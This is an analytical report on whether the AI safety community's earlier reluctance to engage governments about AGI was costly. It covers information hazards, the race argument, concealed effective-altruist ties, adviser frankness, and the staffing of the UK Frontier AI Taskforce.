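# What the AI safety community's early silence toward governments cost

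## The restraint and what would count as its cost

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. No such system existed in the 2010s, but a small community of researchers, funders and campaigners already thought that building one might go catastrophically wrong, perhaps even killing everyone. They wrote papers about this risk, recruited mathematicians, argued on web forums and made friends at the AI companies, but they mostly did not press governments about it. This report calls that habit the restraint. It had exceptions, nobody decreed it, and people kept to it for several reasons. The most distinctive was the fear that a government that grasped what AGI could do might hurry to build it before its rivals did, setting off a race between states.

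The habit of keeping quiet mostly ended after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the end of spring 2023, well-known members of the community were signing open letters about the danger. Critics, many of them insiders, have since argued that the earlier silence did harm. They say governments began to consider AGI in 2023 without experts, draft rules or advisers they trusted, and that companies and security hawks had reached those governments before the safety community did. Judging that complaint requires knowing who kept quiet, and about what.

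### Who kept quiet

The AI safety community was small. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California did almost all the work on AI safety in 2014. Together they spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit AI safety programmes, and they spent perhaps $6.6 million altogether.

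The community grew after that but stayed small. Benjamin Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated that about 400 people worldwide were doing this work full-time in January 2023, with a range from 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, leaving roughly 100 for strategy, governance and advocacy combined.

The AI safety organisations would also have looked odd to a ministry. Most had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Holden Karnofsky noted this in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he was preparing Open Philanthropy, the foundation that became the field's main funder, to make AI a priority. He also found fairly little overlap between the people at these organisations and people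 with real experience in mainstream AI research.

The evidence that such a community had a habit of restraint comes mostly from its own members, and each of them saw a part of it. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described a "quasi-taboo" on the idea of deliberately slowing AI down, but she warned that she had only a one-person window onto a big community and that things might be different in Washington. Carrick Flynn (2017), in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, was better placed to generalise. He managed the Future of Humanity Institute's AI strategy programme and had been its main recruiter for over a year. He reported a "wide consensus" that, a few safe recommendations aside, nobody should propose concrete policy yet. (He later marked the essay as no longer endorsed, which takes something from its advice but not much from its value as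 a record of 2017.)

### Three silences

People who complain that the community "didn't tell governments" tend to conflate three things it didn't tell them. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* (Habryka and Jimenez, 2023) separates them. It is a dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, where much of the community talks, and Olivia Jimenez, who had moved to Washington and grown more sympathetic to people doing policy work there. Jimenez judged the community's habits of discretion one at a time, and her verdicts differed a lot from one habit to the next.

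One subject the AI safety community kept quiet about was AGI's strategic power, because people feared that governments would respond by accelerating AI. Jimenez was unsure whether this silence was good, but leaned towards thinking it was.

People also kept quiet about extinction because they feared ridicule. Habryka said that over the previous five years or so, the governance specialists had usually argued loudest for talking less about existential risk in public, staying out of the media and not approaching important people. They worried about looking like clowns and making it harder to be taken seriously later. Jimenez disliked this silence but understood the reasons for it. She had heard secondhand of at least one person whose colleagues took them less seriously after they raised extinction in a congressional office. She also found the subject awkward to raise herself, because it takes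 so many steps of reasoning to get from "AI might take over" to a policy one could propose to an official.

The last was about affiliations. Some people working on policy hid their links to effective altruism, or asked their friends to. A few had asked Jimenez to play down their friendship if anyone asked how they had met. Habryka thought this was the worst of them, especially after November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a huge fraud that ruined the reputation of its founder, a celebrated effective altruist. He expected officials who discovered the hidden network to find it very hard to trust its members again.

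Only the silence about power was meant to cause delay. People who avoided the word "extinction" so that they could stay in policy discussions were trying to gain credibility, and may well have wanted the government to act sooner. People who hid a friendship were protecting a career or a project. So if the restraint held off a race for a few years, that is a benefit of the silence about power alone. Likewise, if officials came to distrust the community because its members had concealed who they were, the people who merely thought it unwise to advertise AGI to defence ministries aren't to blame for that harm.

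This separation was less clear in meetings than it is on paper. Jimenez said that when extinction took too long to explain, she was tempted to mention it briefly and then dwell on something easier to follow that was still true, typically the danger of misuse by terrorists and foreign adversaries. That is understandable, but an advocate who softened the message for fear of ridicule could end up telling officials about powerful AI in the hands of America's enemies, one of the last things someone afraid of a race would want them to hear.

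Karnofsky's caution doesn't fit any of the three. He worried that raising the profile of AI risk would lead to lurid press coverage and then premature regulation, and that AI researchers who opposed such regulation would turn against the whole subject. He thought that government regulation of AI in 2016 would probably be unhelpful or worse, since it would slow down systems that did a lot of good and posed few risks, or drive research underground or abroad. He was afraid that governments would slow AI down too early, while others were afraid that they would speed it up, and both fears were reasons to keep a low profile. Any guess about what would have happened otherwise has to account for this, because someone talked out of the race argument in 2016 would still have had Karnofsky's reason to keep quiet. Grace collected more such reasons, including that the safety community valued its friendships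 at the AI companies and that regulators knew too little about advanced AI to regulate it well.

### Attention hazard

The idea behind the silence about power is that of an information hazard, which predates the worry about ChatGPT. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. The paper catalogues these hazards and divides them by what gets passed on. This can be specific data, like the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or just an idea, as when a competent physicist hears that one could make a bomb out of nuclear fission and works out the rest.

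In an attention hazard, the ideas or data may already be "known", and the harm comes from "the mere drawing of attention" to the ones that are especially potent. Bostrom explains that an adversary looking for a way to do damage has countless options, most of them unlikely to work well. If the defenders all start talking about viruses, they show the adversary where to look, and the more they focus on their real weak points, the more their discussion helps the adversary. He therefore thought it was a mistake to assume that an idea already in the public domain can do no further harm.

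Bostrom's concept of an attention hazard applies a little differently to AGI. His example features an enemy who wants to hurt people, while a government that decides to build AGI quickly probably wants to protect its citizens, or at least to avoid losing to someone worse. His general definition still covers this case, since it requires only that the information lead to harm. But a government that hears AGI could kill its own population might decide to leave it alone or restrain those who are building it, whereas explaining that a weapon is dangerous won't stop a terrorist from wanting it. Drawing a government's attention to AGI could therefore lead it to race or to regulate, and the term "attention hazard" describes only the first possibility.

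Bostrom also noted that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion of an idea often make it more attractive, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that there is something worth hiding. He described a separate "signaling hazard" that matches the silence about extinction almost exactly. Serious scholars avoid a topic that attracts crackpots in order to protect their reputations, and society goes without the research.

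By 2017 this way of thinking was common in the community. Flynn listed "info/attention/reputation hazards" among the big open questions of AI strategy. One of his reasons for holding back on policy was that it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one.

### The race argument as Campos made it

The fullest version came late. On 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Siméon Campos published a post under the username simeon_c (2022), in *AGI Timelines in Governance*. His subject was how the right strategy depends on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. One of his recommendations for the earlier case was to avoid publicising AGI risk among the general public. Putting the post together with his replies to commenters, the argument goes like this:

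1. Officials know very little about AGI. Campos said that at an AI summit that autumn very few people had even heard of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020.
2. It is difficult to explain why AGI is dangerous without also explaining why it is powerful.
3. Officials may act on the power and disregard the danger. Governments and defence establishments, Campos wrote, have a worrying record of not caring whether a powerful technology is dangerous.
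4. If they do act, it will make a large difference. He guessed that the most expensive training runs cost no more than $200 million, while even a country like France could put in $50 billion on its own and bring AGI forward considerably.
5. If AGI is only a few years away, there is little to gain that would make up for this risk. Laws take years, and he gave 70% to the view that national policy would have no strong positive effect in time.

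So a warning meant to alarm governments may prompt them to pursue AI themselves. The second step seems to me nearly undeniable, and the argument depends mostly on the third.

Campos explained how a government could hear about the danger and race anyway. He expected almost any country to react by saying that China is developing bad AGIs, so we had better develop safe ones first. Officials might think this way because they are mainly worried about misuse, which makes it sensible to want the technology in their own hands. Or they might accept that AGI could escape anyone's control, but still trust their own engineers to be more careful than China's.

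People seldom mention that he meant the advice to hold only while governments don't know much about AGI. Once they are already discussing it, he wrote, talking to them about accidental risks is probably a good strategy. He also argued that if AGI is more than a decade off, governments will find out about its power anyway, and somebody should make sure they hear about the risks. By his own account, then, the case for silence would lapse as governments learned about AGI, and ChatGPT was hastening that as he wrote. On 27 December he told a commenter that releases in 2023 might make almost everyone who mattered aware of AGI.

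The recommendation also comes with a figure of 60%. In a note, Campos defined such figures as the chance that a strategy is more promising under one timeline than under the other, so the 60% is not the chance that avoiding publicity is right. If keeping quiet does 1 unit of harm when AGI comes before 2030 and 5 units when it comes later, it is "more promising" under the short timeline but still bad advice under both. Misha Yagudin complained in a comment that such figures leave out how much better the strategy is, which is what one would want to know. Campos said that his estimates would change easily.

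Two other commenters attacked the argument directly. Karl von Wendt, a novelist with a forthcoming book about AGI, thought it was far too late to keep the subject quiet, given the books and articles already in print. Bostrom's account of attention hazards is a decent answer to that, since ministers may not have noticed an idea that has already been published. Haydn Belfield's objection is harder to answer. He expected governments to become central players as soon as anyone got near advanced AI, whatever the safety community did. He compared the case with cyber weapons, which people in the late 1990s had expected the private sector to dominate but which the major states ended up directing. If Belfield is right, silence can affect when governments get involved and what they have heard by then, but it can't keep them out.

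### Four alleged costs and a test

What critics say governments lacked when they did arrive comes to four things:

- They lacked technical capacity: their own staff, computing power and access to models, with which they could judge AI systems for themselves.
- They lacked regulatory groundwork, meaning definitions, draft provisions, standards and legal powers that somebody had prepared in advance.
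- They had no safety interlocutor, a person or body that officials trusted to advise them on AI dangers.
- They took their first frame, the description of AGI that officials met first, from companies and security hawks.

A commenter raised at least part of this concern at the time. Replying to Flynn's essay in 2017, they warned that if the strategists declined to recommend policies, other people would do so and gain the influence. They also thought it better for policymakers to encounter AI as a safety issue than as a source of national military advantage.

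A government can lack something for many reasons, so a gap counts as a cost of silence only if it meets three conditions. First, the gap must have existed when it mattered. An empty office in 2016 did no harm if there was nothing yet for its staff to examine. Second, earlier talks would probably have filled it. That is doubtful if, for example, a ministry knew it needed machine-learning engineers but couldn't match what companies paid. Third, the gap could not have been easily fixed later. Money and a few months of hiring can fix some gaps, but a bad first impression may be much harder to repair.

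The middle part is difficult because it depends on who would have spoken earlier, what they would have said and what would have happened as a result, which nobody can check. For example, speaking earlier might not have given legislators the draft bill they lacked in 2023, because in 2017 Flynn did not know what such a bill should contain. He thought it unclear whether intellectual property law for machine learning should be tighter or looser, whether there should be a national AI lab, and whether developers should face strict liability for accidents. The recommendations he did consider robust were to fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good and avoid arms races, with a tentative fourth about joint research between governments. These would have given a legislator very little to put in a bill.

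So there could have been just as few draft proposals ready in 2023 even if everyone had talked freely. The best reply is that people find out what to ask for partly by talking. Once a proposal is public, critics and lawyers can start improving it, even if the first version is poor. On that view, the silence caused some of the ignorance, and the missing drafts might count as a cost of the silence after all.

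## What people in the field say was lost

### A year, or eight

Oliver Habryka thinks the silence wasted at least a year, and perhaps eight. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, his 2023 dialogue with Olivia Jimenez, he blamed the governance specialists, who had argued most strongly for saying less. He said people tired of their advice after FTX collapsed and started to speak in public. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote an article for *Time*. The Center for AI Safety collected signatures for a statement on extinction, and the investor Ian Hogarth wrote an essay. Habryka thought these public statements were what had moved policy.

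He guessed that people could have done the same at least a year earlier. He also saw a decent chance that they could have made the subject respectable in 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, were already taking an interest. He said the community held back because it wanted to stay on good terms with the AI companies and with people in government who would be put off by anyone who sounded extreme.

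That explanation doesn't include the fear of a race. So if Habryka is right about the lost years, most of the blame belongs to people who feared ridicule or valued their friends at the companies, and very little to people who were afraid to tell defence ministries about AGI.

He wasn't sure he was right. He called this "just one story" and gave another, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 made all the difference, and officials would have laughed at anyone who raised the subject earlier. He thought the interest in 2015 was decent evidence against this second story. He also thought it possible that a movement needs some people working quietly inside institutions and others shouting outside, and that the community had struck a fair balance. Jimenez leaned towards the second story. She was glad that the Center for AI Safety had spoken up, and doubted that the governance people would have done it first.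 But she wasn't convinced that anyone could have talked loudly about extinction before ChatGPT without the blowback they feared.

The evidence from 2015 is weaker than Habryka made it sound. Gates, Musk and Hassabis were technologists who already found it easy to believe in powerful AI, and none of them was an official. Musk went on to help found OpenAI that December, much as someone worried about attention hazards would have predicted. A former MIRI researcher gave better evidence that outsiders could follow the argument. They had been telling colleagues since about 2017 that ordinary people understood it easily, having tried it on Uber drivers, academics and strangers at parties. But a legislator who agrees has to give time to the issue and risk their reputation, which an Uber driver does not. Nobody seems to have tested, before ChatGPT and in a way that outsiders can check, whether legislators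 would do so.

Readers of the dialogue also disputed Habryka's account of why people began to talk. One thought that FTX had basically nothing to do with it, and that people spoke up because everyone could now see ChatGPT for themselves, which made others more likely to take the worry seriously. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky had begun to warn people while FTX was still thriving. If the end of a stifling consensus made the difference, people could have ended it in 2021. But the same open letters might have been ignored that year if ChatGPT made the difference. FTX collapsed in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

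A commenter who worked at OpenAI wrote that "doomers" had been far too pessimistic about governance before ChatGPT, and recalled predicting this at the time in arguments with Yudkowsky. The comment's reasoning counts against Habryka's lost year, though. Its rule of thumb is that people take AI risk seriously in proportion to how seriously they take AGI, and the commenter inferred from this that the regulatory interest of 2023 wasn't feasible until after ChatGPT. On this view, the pessimists were wrong about whether governments would ever respond, but it doesn't follow that governments would have responded in 2018. The commenter did think Washington's policy people wasted time after ChatGPT, when they were slower to speak plainly than they should have been.

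The person who replied had been one of the pessimists from about 2018 to 2021. They conceded that they had been wrong to expect AI progress to keep looking like business as usual to nearly everyone. But they still thought it pretty likely that governments would do something "actively catastrophically counter-productive" within the next few years, so they didn't concede that they had been too gloomy about governments. They also stood by their main objection from that period, which was that they knew of no policy that seemed to help and disliked watching effective altruists seek positions of power without any idea what to do with them.

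### Why nobody had a plan in the drawer

In the summer of 2023 Ras1513, who had read LessWrong for at least ten years, asked the forum why the alignment community had been so unprepared. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.) Ras1513 wanted to know why nobody had written plans in advance, to have ready once the public cared. This question was narrower than Habryka's complaint that nobody had campaigned before then.

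This version of the complaint holds even if Habryka's second story is true. If officials in 2021 would have laughed at anyone who mentioned AGI, that was a good reason not to meet with them, but it didn't justify failing to write the briefing papers.

Several people answered that there had been nobody to write them. One, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, remembered a discussion there in about 2019 about the growing hostility between researchers on AI safety and researchers on AI ethics, who study harms such as bias. This person expected a public fight once worries about AI went mainstream. They proposed visits to each other's conferences, and papers that explained one camp's concerns in the other's language, but no one had time for it. According to this person, the institute had dozens of topics that each deserved its own organisation but got about a fifth of one junior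 employee's time. Even with hindsight, they thought the senior staff had spent their time well. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that people at the United Nations later read.

That answer is hard to dismiss because the community was so small. Anyone who argues that the community should have prepared for 2023 needs to say what other work it should have dropped.

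Other people said they had prepared for a different future. In the early 2000s, people usually imagined that a bright person would build AGI in a basement, because they thought insight mattered more than resources. Many also expected it to far surpass human abilities soon afterwards. Someone who believed both had little reason to approach a government, whether or not they worried about a race. Another commenter, who had gone to work at an AI company partly to advise the people making important decisions, had assumed that the community's requests would get bolder gradually as more people were persuaded. They were surprised by how sudden the change was, and said that if they had foreseen it, they would have wanted some "huge asks" ready.

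At least one person, a commenter from the Center for AI Safety, wrote that by 2022 they could see a surge of interest coming. Language models were nearing the score on a standard knowledge test at which the commenter thought Google would start to see AI as a threat to its search engine. They had also met well-connected guests who were growing anxious about AI at a rich person's party before ChatGPT came out. So they cut back on technical research and wrote introductions to the subject for experts and the public. Though this prepared them well for 2023, they didn't think earlier was always better, and they held one finished paper back for months so that it would come out after GPT-4.

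Some commenters rejected the premise. One thought public communication had gone "pretty dang well" since ChatGPT. Credible people had signed statements, mainstream newspapers had published sympathetic articles, and the British government was putting millions into safety research, all just after the FTX scandal. This commenter credited 20 years of groundwork by the same community that Ras1513 was calling unprepared. They argued that only someone who measured success by progress towards strict international treaties could call the result an utter failure. Another commenter found it astounding that "contrarian weirdos with below-average social skills" had got so far.

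During the years of restraint, people wrote books, trained researchers and built organisations that could gather famous signatures at short notice. A commenter who had lived in Washington for about a year and a half said they knew 10 to 20 people decently well who worked on AI policy full-time or were mainly motivated by it, and had met perhaps 100 others. Most of them had started before 2022 and had ordinary-looking jobs at think tanks or in government. Few of them spent their time on LessWrong. Ras1513 called this an important and encouraging takeaway.

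But the people who rejected the premise were mostly answering a different question, whether the community could win attention in 2023. They showed that it could. They said less about what it wanted governments to do with that attention, and the commenter at the AI company admitted to having been caught out on this point.

Hindsight affects all of this testimony. One respondent accused Ras1513 of ignoring the many other futures the community might have prepared for, and Ras1513 agreed that the problem was obvious only in retrospect. Someone else argued that nobody could have known years ahead what to ask for or which objections to expect, so a plan would have gone out of date every couple of years. If ChatGPT had flopped, unread briefing papers from 2019 would now look like a waste of the field's few people.

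In April 2025 a LessWrong post was still asking, *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance and outreach?* By then the public had known about ChatGPT for more than two years, so surprise can't explain why the forum's attention was elsewhere.

### Hidden ties

The concealment that bothered Habryka most was in how some effective altruists in Washington recruited. Several of them had told him that people were steering friends into important policy jobs, asking them to keep quiet about how well they knew each other, and punishing those who spoke openly about it. He added that the failures of such a practice stay hidden, because the people who know about them have every reason to cover them up.

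FTX had hardened his view, partly because of how it lobbied. He believed, from conversations with people who seemed well informed, that it had been less than a year away from getting rules that would have given it a near monopoly on US derivatives trading. He couldn't really distinguish FTX's methods from those other effective altruists were using, though he noticed some differences.

Habryka's main example of evasiveness was Jason Matheny, who once worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and runs RAND, a large research organisation that advises the American government. Habryka said in the dialogue that a senator had already mentioned "apocalyptic risks from AI" and asked how likely they were and how soon they might come, and that Matheny "just responded with 'I don't know'".

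Habryka had given a fuller account a few days earlier, in a comment on an essay by Leahy and Gabe of the AI company Conjecture, who argued that safety people were lying by hiding their beliefs. In Habryka's account, Senator Gary Peters mentioned "various catastrophic projections" from experts and asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Matheny did say that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question. But he then listed things worth doing whether AGI was near or far, including standards with third-party tests and audits, and tracking where large amounts of computing power go.

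That is much less damning than the short version, which turned "catastrophic" into "apocalyptic" and left out the policy proposals. Habryka's case also rests on his view of what Matheny privately believed, since "I don't know" is an honest answer from someone who doesn't know. Another commenter thought it a bit of a stretch to call the answer a lie, though they too found it disappointing. Habryka himself wasn't sure it counted as a lie, and said people in the field regarded Matheny as one of its more open and honest members. Still, a senator had asked about AGI directly, in public, and one of the people in the country best placed to estimate the danger didn't give an estimate.

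The press described the network before its members did. In 2023 *Politico* published reports on who was funding AI advisers in Washington. Habryka summed up two of its pieces as trying to show that an effective altruist conspiracy held a lot of unaccountable power there. He was fairly happy about them, and so was Jimenez, though she wished people had said it all first instead of being found out. She added that, as far as she could tell, the exposure had so far done very little to block anyone's work, which counts against the more dramatic fears.

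Habryka expected worse to follow, predicting a "McCarthy-esque immune reaction" in the American and British governments once officials noticed how much power a tight-knit group with a strong shared ideology had acquired. He thought they would suspect everyone because they couldn't tell who belonged to the group. One reader suggested, without much confidence, that there was little trust to lose because people in politics never assume good faith in their opponents. Another relayed Habryka's answer that people in Washington forgive a politician who promises a policy and doesn't deliver it, but not a person who misrepresents their affiliations.

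Habryka's forecast soon seemed to be coming true. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, some of whose members had ties to effective altruism, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. A reader called Habryka's warning "increasingly prescient", but added that they weren't saying the reaction had already begun.

A backlash did come, but in a different form. In April 2026 *Have we already lost?* described key members of the Trump administration as openly opposed to AI safety. It reported that some of them believed the whole field was an attempt at regulatory capture by Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Regulatory capture is when a company bends regulation to its own advantage. That November, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined legislation that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory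 capture", Axios reported.

Anthropic drew suspicion because it was asking for rules in the market where it sells its products. It's hard to blame this on silence about AGI. Amodei was talking about the danger as loudly as anyone in the industry, and people who suspect a company of inventing a danger for profit are unlikely to be reassured to learn that it could have started warning earlier. The suspicion also doesn't look much like the reaction Habryka had in mind, in which officials discover a hidden network and panic, because Anthropic wasn't hiding.

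Concealment probably made the suspicion easier to believe. When some advisers have played down their friendships, a critic can suggest that the rest are doing the same. The ties between the community and Anthropic are also real. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, has called Anthropic the implicit cultural, financial and leadership centre of effective altruism. Full disclosure wouldn't have removed those ties. An adviser who announced in 2023 that half their friends worked at AI companies would have been more honest, but would also have given Sacks better evidence for the same argument.

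Any trust the community lost through secrecy was more likely lost because people concealed their affiliations than because they kept quiet about AGI's strategic power. None of this testimony describes an official who distrusted safety people for that silence. The rest of the damage seems to come from the community's closeness to the companies.

### Advisers with access

Critics complain that governments had no safety adviser they trusted when AGI reached their agenda. They also complain that a hidden network of safety advisers had too much influence over governments, which is hard to reconcile with the first complaint.

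Matheny is the clearest counterexample to the first complaint. He co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's strategic plan for AI research in 2016, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington, and then went on to lead RAND. He did much of that during the years of restraint. The British government also found safety researchers to advise its AI Taskforce within months of wanting them. If the gap was a shortage of people officials would listen to, it was smaller than the critics suggest.

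Both complaints could be partly true if the advisers had access but held back the main thing they believed. Jimenez's testimony suggests this. She said the usual message from governance people was roughly that AI has immense potential and immense risks, that China might misuse it or it might get out of control, and that we should balance innovation with safety. She wouldn't call this lying, but she objected that it doesn't sound like someone who thinks we might all die. Officials had started to mention catastrophic risk in press releases, but she doubted that they took a 10% chance of doom seriously, and if they didn't, the advisers hadn't got through to them. She added that sounding deeply alarmed sometimes gets people laughed out of the room.

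That makes the loss of a safety interlocutor harder to prove than if nobody had filled the role. The claim is that a franker person would have kept the same access and achieved more. If Matheny had told Senator Peters that the risk was 20%, he might have become the most influential witness of the year, or he might have stopped getting invitations.

Independence is a separate problem from frankness. In 2026, after the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board, Ngo wrote that almost the entire safety community had been unwilling to say things that might offend OpenAI's executives. He included himself, saying that fear of antagonizing them had governed much of what he did while he worked there. His history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), argues that alignment researchers helped the three leading companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". Ngo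 was describing silence towards companies, but it would also harm governments, because an official who wants to know whether OpenAI is being reckless needs an adviser who is willing to say so if it is.

The access won in October 2026 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do and how dangerous they are, is a test of this. Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's, and that it could require narrow redactions in their reports but couldn't veto the reports. So a safety organisation can become trusted enough to look around inside a leading company and publish what it finds. The field had by then spoken openly about catastrophic risk for more than three years, which evidently hadn't made it too disreputable to work with.

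But this trust came from a company, so a government that relies on METR's view of Anthropic's models is also relying on Anthropic's willingness to let METR in. Ngo groups METR with Christiano's organisation in a "pragmatic" cluster that he considers far too averse to conflict with the AI companies. METR's right to publish without a veto is a fair reply to him, but it might not satisfy an official who already thinks AI safety is a front for Anthropic. Such an official would probably have been just as suspicious if METR's staff had gone to Washington in 2016.

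### Alfour's charge

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the advocacy group ControlAI's campaign to brief legislators directly about extinction, says the silence never ended. In February 2026 he accused most AI policy organisations and think tanks of still avoiding the subject because they worried about respectability and the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. Before his campaign, he wrote, many experts had warned him that politicians couldn't hear about extinction, superintelligence or binding regulation, and some had told him to talk about "current issues" instead.

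Alfour thinks these experts misunderstood what was difficult. He breaks the work into getting a lawmaker's attention, informing them, persuading them and finding something for them to do. He says persuasion is the easiest of these, because lawmakers care about staying alive like everyone else, but most of those he met had never heard of AGI. By his account, the community spent a decade producing clever alternatives to plainly informing people, each defensible on its own. As a result, it informed the public and the elites ten years too late, and the AI companies got a head start.

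Alfour's best evidence is that ControlAI's briefings won public support from British lawmakers, which shows that mentioning extinction doesn't end every conversation. But the briefings took place years after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show what lawmakers would have done in 2016. The evidence that other groups are avoiding the subject is thinner. Alfour didn't name the experts who warned him, and a critic replied that it was hard to judge how wrong they had been without knowing who they were or exactly what they had said. When pressed, Alfour pointed out that a report on AI trends by the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, doesn't mention extinction, but the institute may have left it out for other reasons.

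He had made a similar charge in a 2023 essay, written with Leahy and credited to him as "Gabe". They claimed that many people in AI safety privately believed there was more than a 10% chance of everyone dying unless AGI progress stopped, and were hiding it. Since both accusations come from him, they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

The replies to that essay show why it's hard to infer concealment from moderation. One commenter gave rough numbers for their own beliefs:

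- They put the chance of doom at 35% overall.
- An executive order pausing the scaling of AI in 2024 would bring it down to 25%.
- A good regulatory agency, set up by law the same year, would bring it down to 5%.
- Full international coordination to halt AI progress for at least ten years would bring it down to 3%.

Someone with those beliefs can campaign for a regulator without mentioning a pause and still be honest, because they think the regulator does most of the good and is easier to get. Some of what people in California see as timidity may also just be a lower estimate of the risk. The commenter who had lived in Washington reported that policy people there tended to put the chance of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, while 30% or more was common on LessWrong.

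The best evidence that people do hold back came from another commenter under the same essay, who had interviewed a number of policy people while evaluating a grant. The commenter thought most of them worried more about an AI takeover than about bioweapons, but raised bioweapons first because others took that threat more seriously. Nearly all of them also worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". For example, some young enthusiasts might get meetings with congressional staff, propose a licensing scheme for AI and reveal that they don't know how Congress works. The staff would be polite, then laugh about it afterwards. If an established think tank brought a similar proposal six months later, the staff would already associate the idea with fools.

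The commenter believed this effect was real and also suspected that it pushed everyone towards saying the same respectable things, so the range of acceptable opinion never widened. One interviewee disagreed with the rest and wanted a new advocacy group to say whatever it believed without coordinating its message with anyone.

These interviews are about the most systematic testimony available, and they are one person's impressions of an unstated number of conversations. Harder evidence is even scarcer. The commenter and Jimenez had each heard second-hand of at least one effective altruist in Washington who lost standing after admitting to a fear of AI takeover. They may have heard about the same case, so a good part of the community's caution about the word "extinction" may rest on a single story that neither of them witnessed.

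The people giving these accounts also have a stake in the answer. Alfour was raising money for ControlAI, and complained that funders kept asking him why they shouldn't back something less troublesome. His case for funding is stronger if silence was the great mistake. Jimenez says in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* that she had worked at Conjecture for about half a year and left with doubts about its integrity. Habryka said that Conjecture had itself pressed him to delete comments critical of OpenAI from LessWrong because they would upset its diplomacy with the AI companies, though Jimenez had heard a somewhat different version. ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, which are convincing AI-made images and recordings of real people. Alfour says that it took on such short campaigns partly to start bringing in funding. Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and guessed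 that its real purpose was to slow AI down, but Alfour rejected the criticism.

The critics may still be right, since people often found advocacy groups because they have noticed a real mistake. But the people they accuse are in a poor position to answer. The commenter from OpenAI observed that policy people in Washington can't talk about their part in successes such as executive orders, so outsiders underrate both the work and the compromises that went into it. A staffer who got a safety clause into an order by never mentioning extinction has to keep that quiet, while a campaigner can publish a list of every lawmaker who signed.

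## What staffing records show about technical capacity

Technical capacity is the best documented of the four things critics say governments lacked, because governments tend to publicize their hires. The British records are the fullest. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, the investor whose essay Habryka had praised, became chair of a new AI taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department had about 1,500 civil servants, and Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, meaning someone who works on the most capable models of the day. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused his PhD to join that April.

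The figure covers only one department, which Rishi Sunak's government had created just four months earlier out of parts of older ministries. Britain had technical staff elsewhere, including at GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, and in the prime minister's own data science team, which helped the Taskforce with computing power. But the ministry in charge of AI policy had only one person who knew the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and it apparently had nobody until April, five months after ChatGPT's release.

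People with that background rarely went to work for a government. Stanford University's AI Index for 2023 reported that 0.7% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took government jobs in 2021, while about 65% went into industry. (This understates what a government can get, since it leaves out people who move across in mid-career, and Rajkumar hadn't finished his doctorate.)

In May 2023, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said that nobody in government could get AI right, while arguing that the companies should set the first rules themselves. A ministry with one researcher can't easily answer this argument, because its premise is close to true. Hogarth's report quoted the remark as something that had to stop being true. The shortage therefore existed when it mattered, so the claim passes the first part of the test.

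### Fifty years in eleven weeks

Hogarth's team grew very fast, though the government kept changing how it measured the growth.

| Date | What the government reported |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | One frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience |
| 7 September 2023 | Over 50 years of collective experience |
| 30 October 2023 | 150 years of collective experience |
| February 2024 | 23 new researchers since October |
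| May 2024 | Over 30 technical researchers |

The September total of staff members' combined years of experience came 11 weeks into the Taskforce's work. The second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce* (Hogarth, 2023), gives the October total and records that the research team's capacity had tripled. After that, the government reported the number of staff rather than their years of experience.

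"Years of experience" is the total time that everyone on the team has worked in the field. It shows that the recruits weren't all fresh graduates, which was useful to know about a team built in a hurry. But 150 years could mean 15 people with ten years each or 50 people with three, and a team of 50 can run many more tests. One professor with 20 years of experience also adds more to the total than four engineers who have each spent the past four years training large language models, though in 2023 the engineers may have been scarcer.

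The totals are also hard to reconcile with the later headcounts. If 23 researchers joined between October and February, and the team in May wasn't much bigger than 30, then only about ten of its members can have been there in October. If those ten had 150 years of experience between them, that would be 15 years each, so the average career would have begun in 2008, several years before neural networks came to dominate the field. Some people may have left after Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, or the total may have included part-timers. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge was helping to plan the research in the run-up to the summit.

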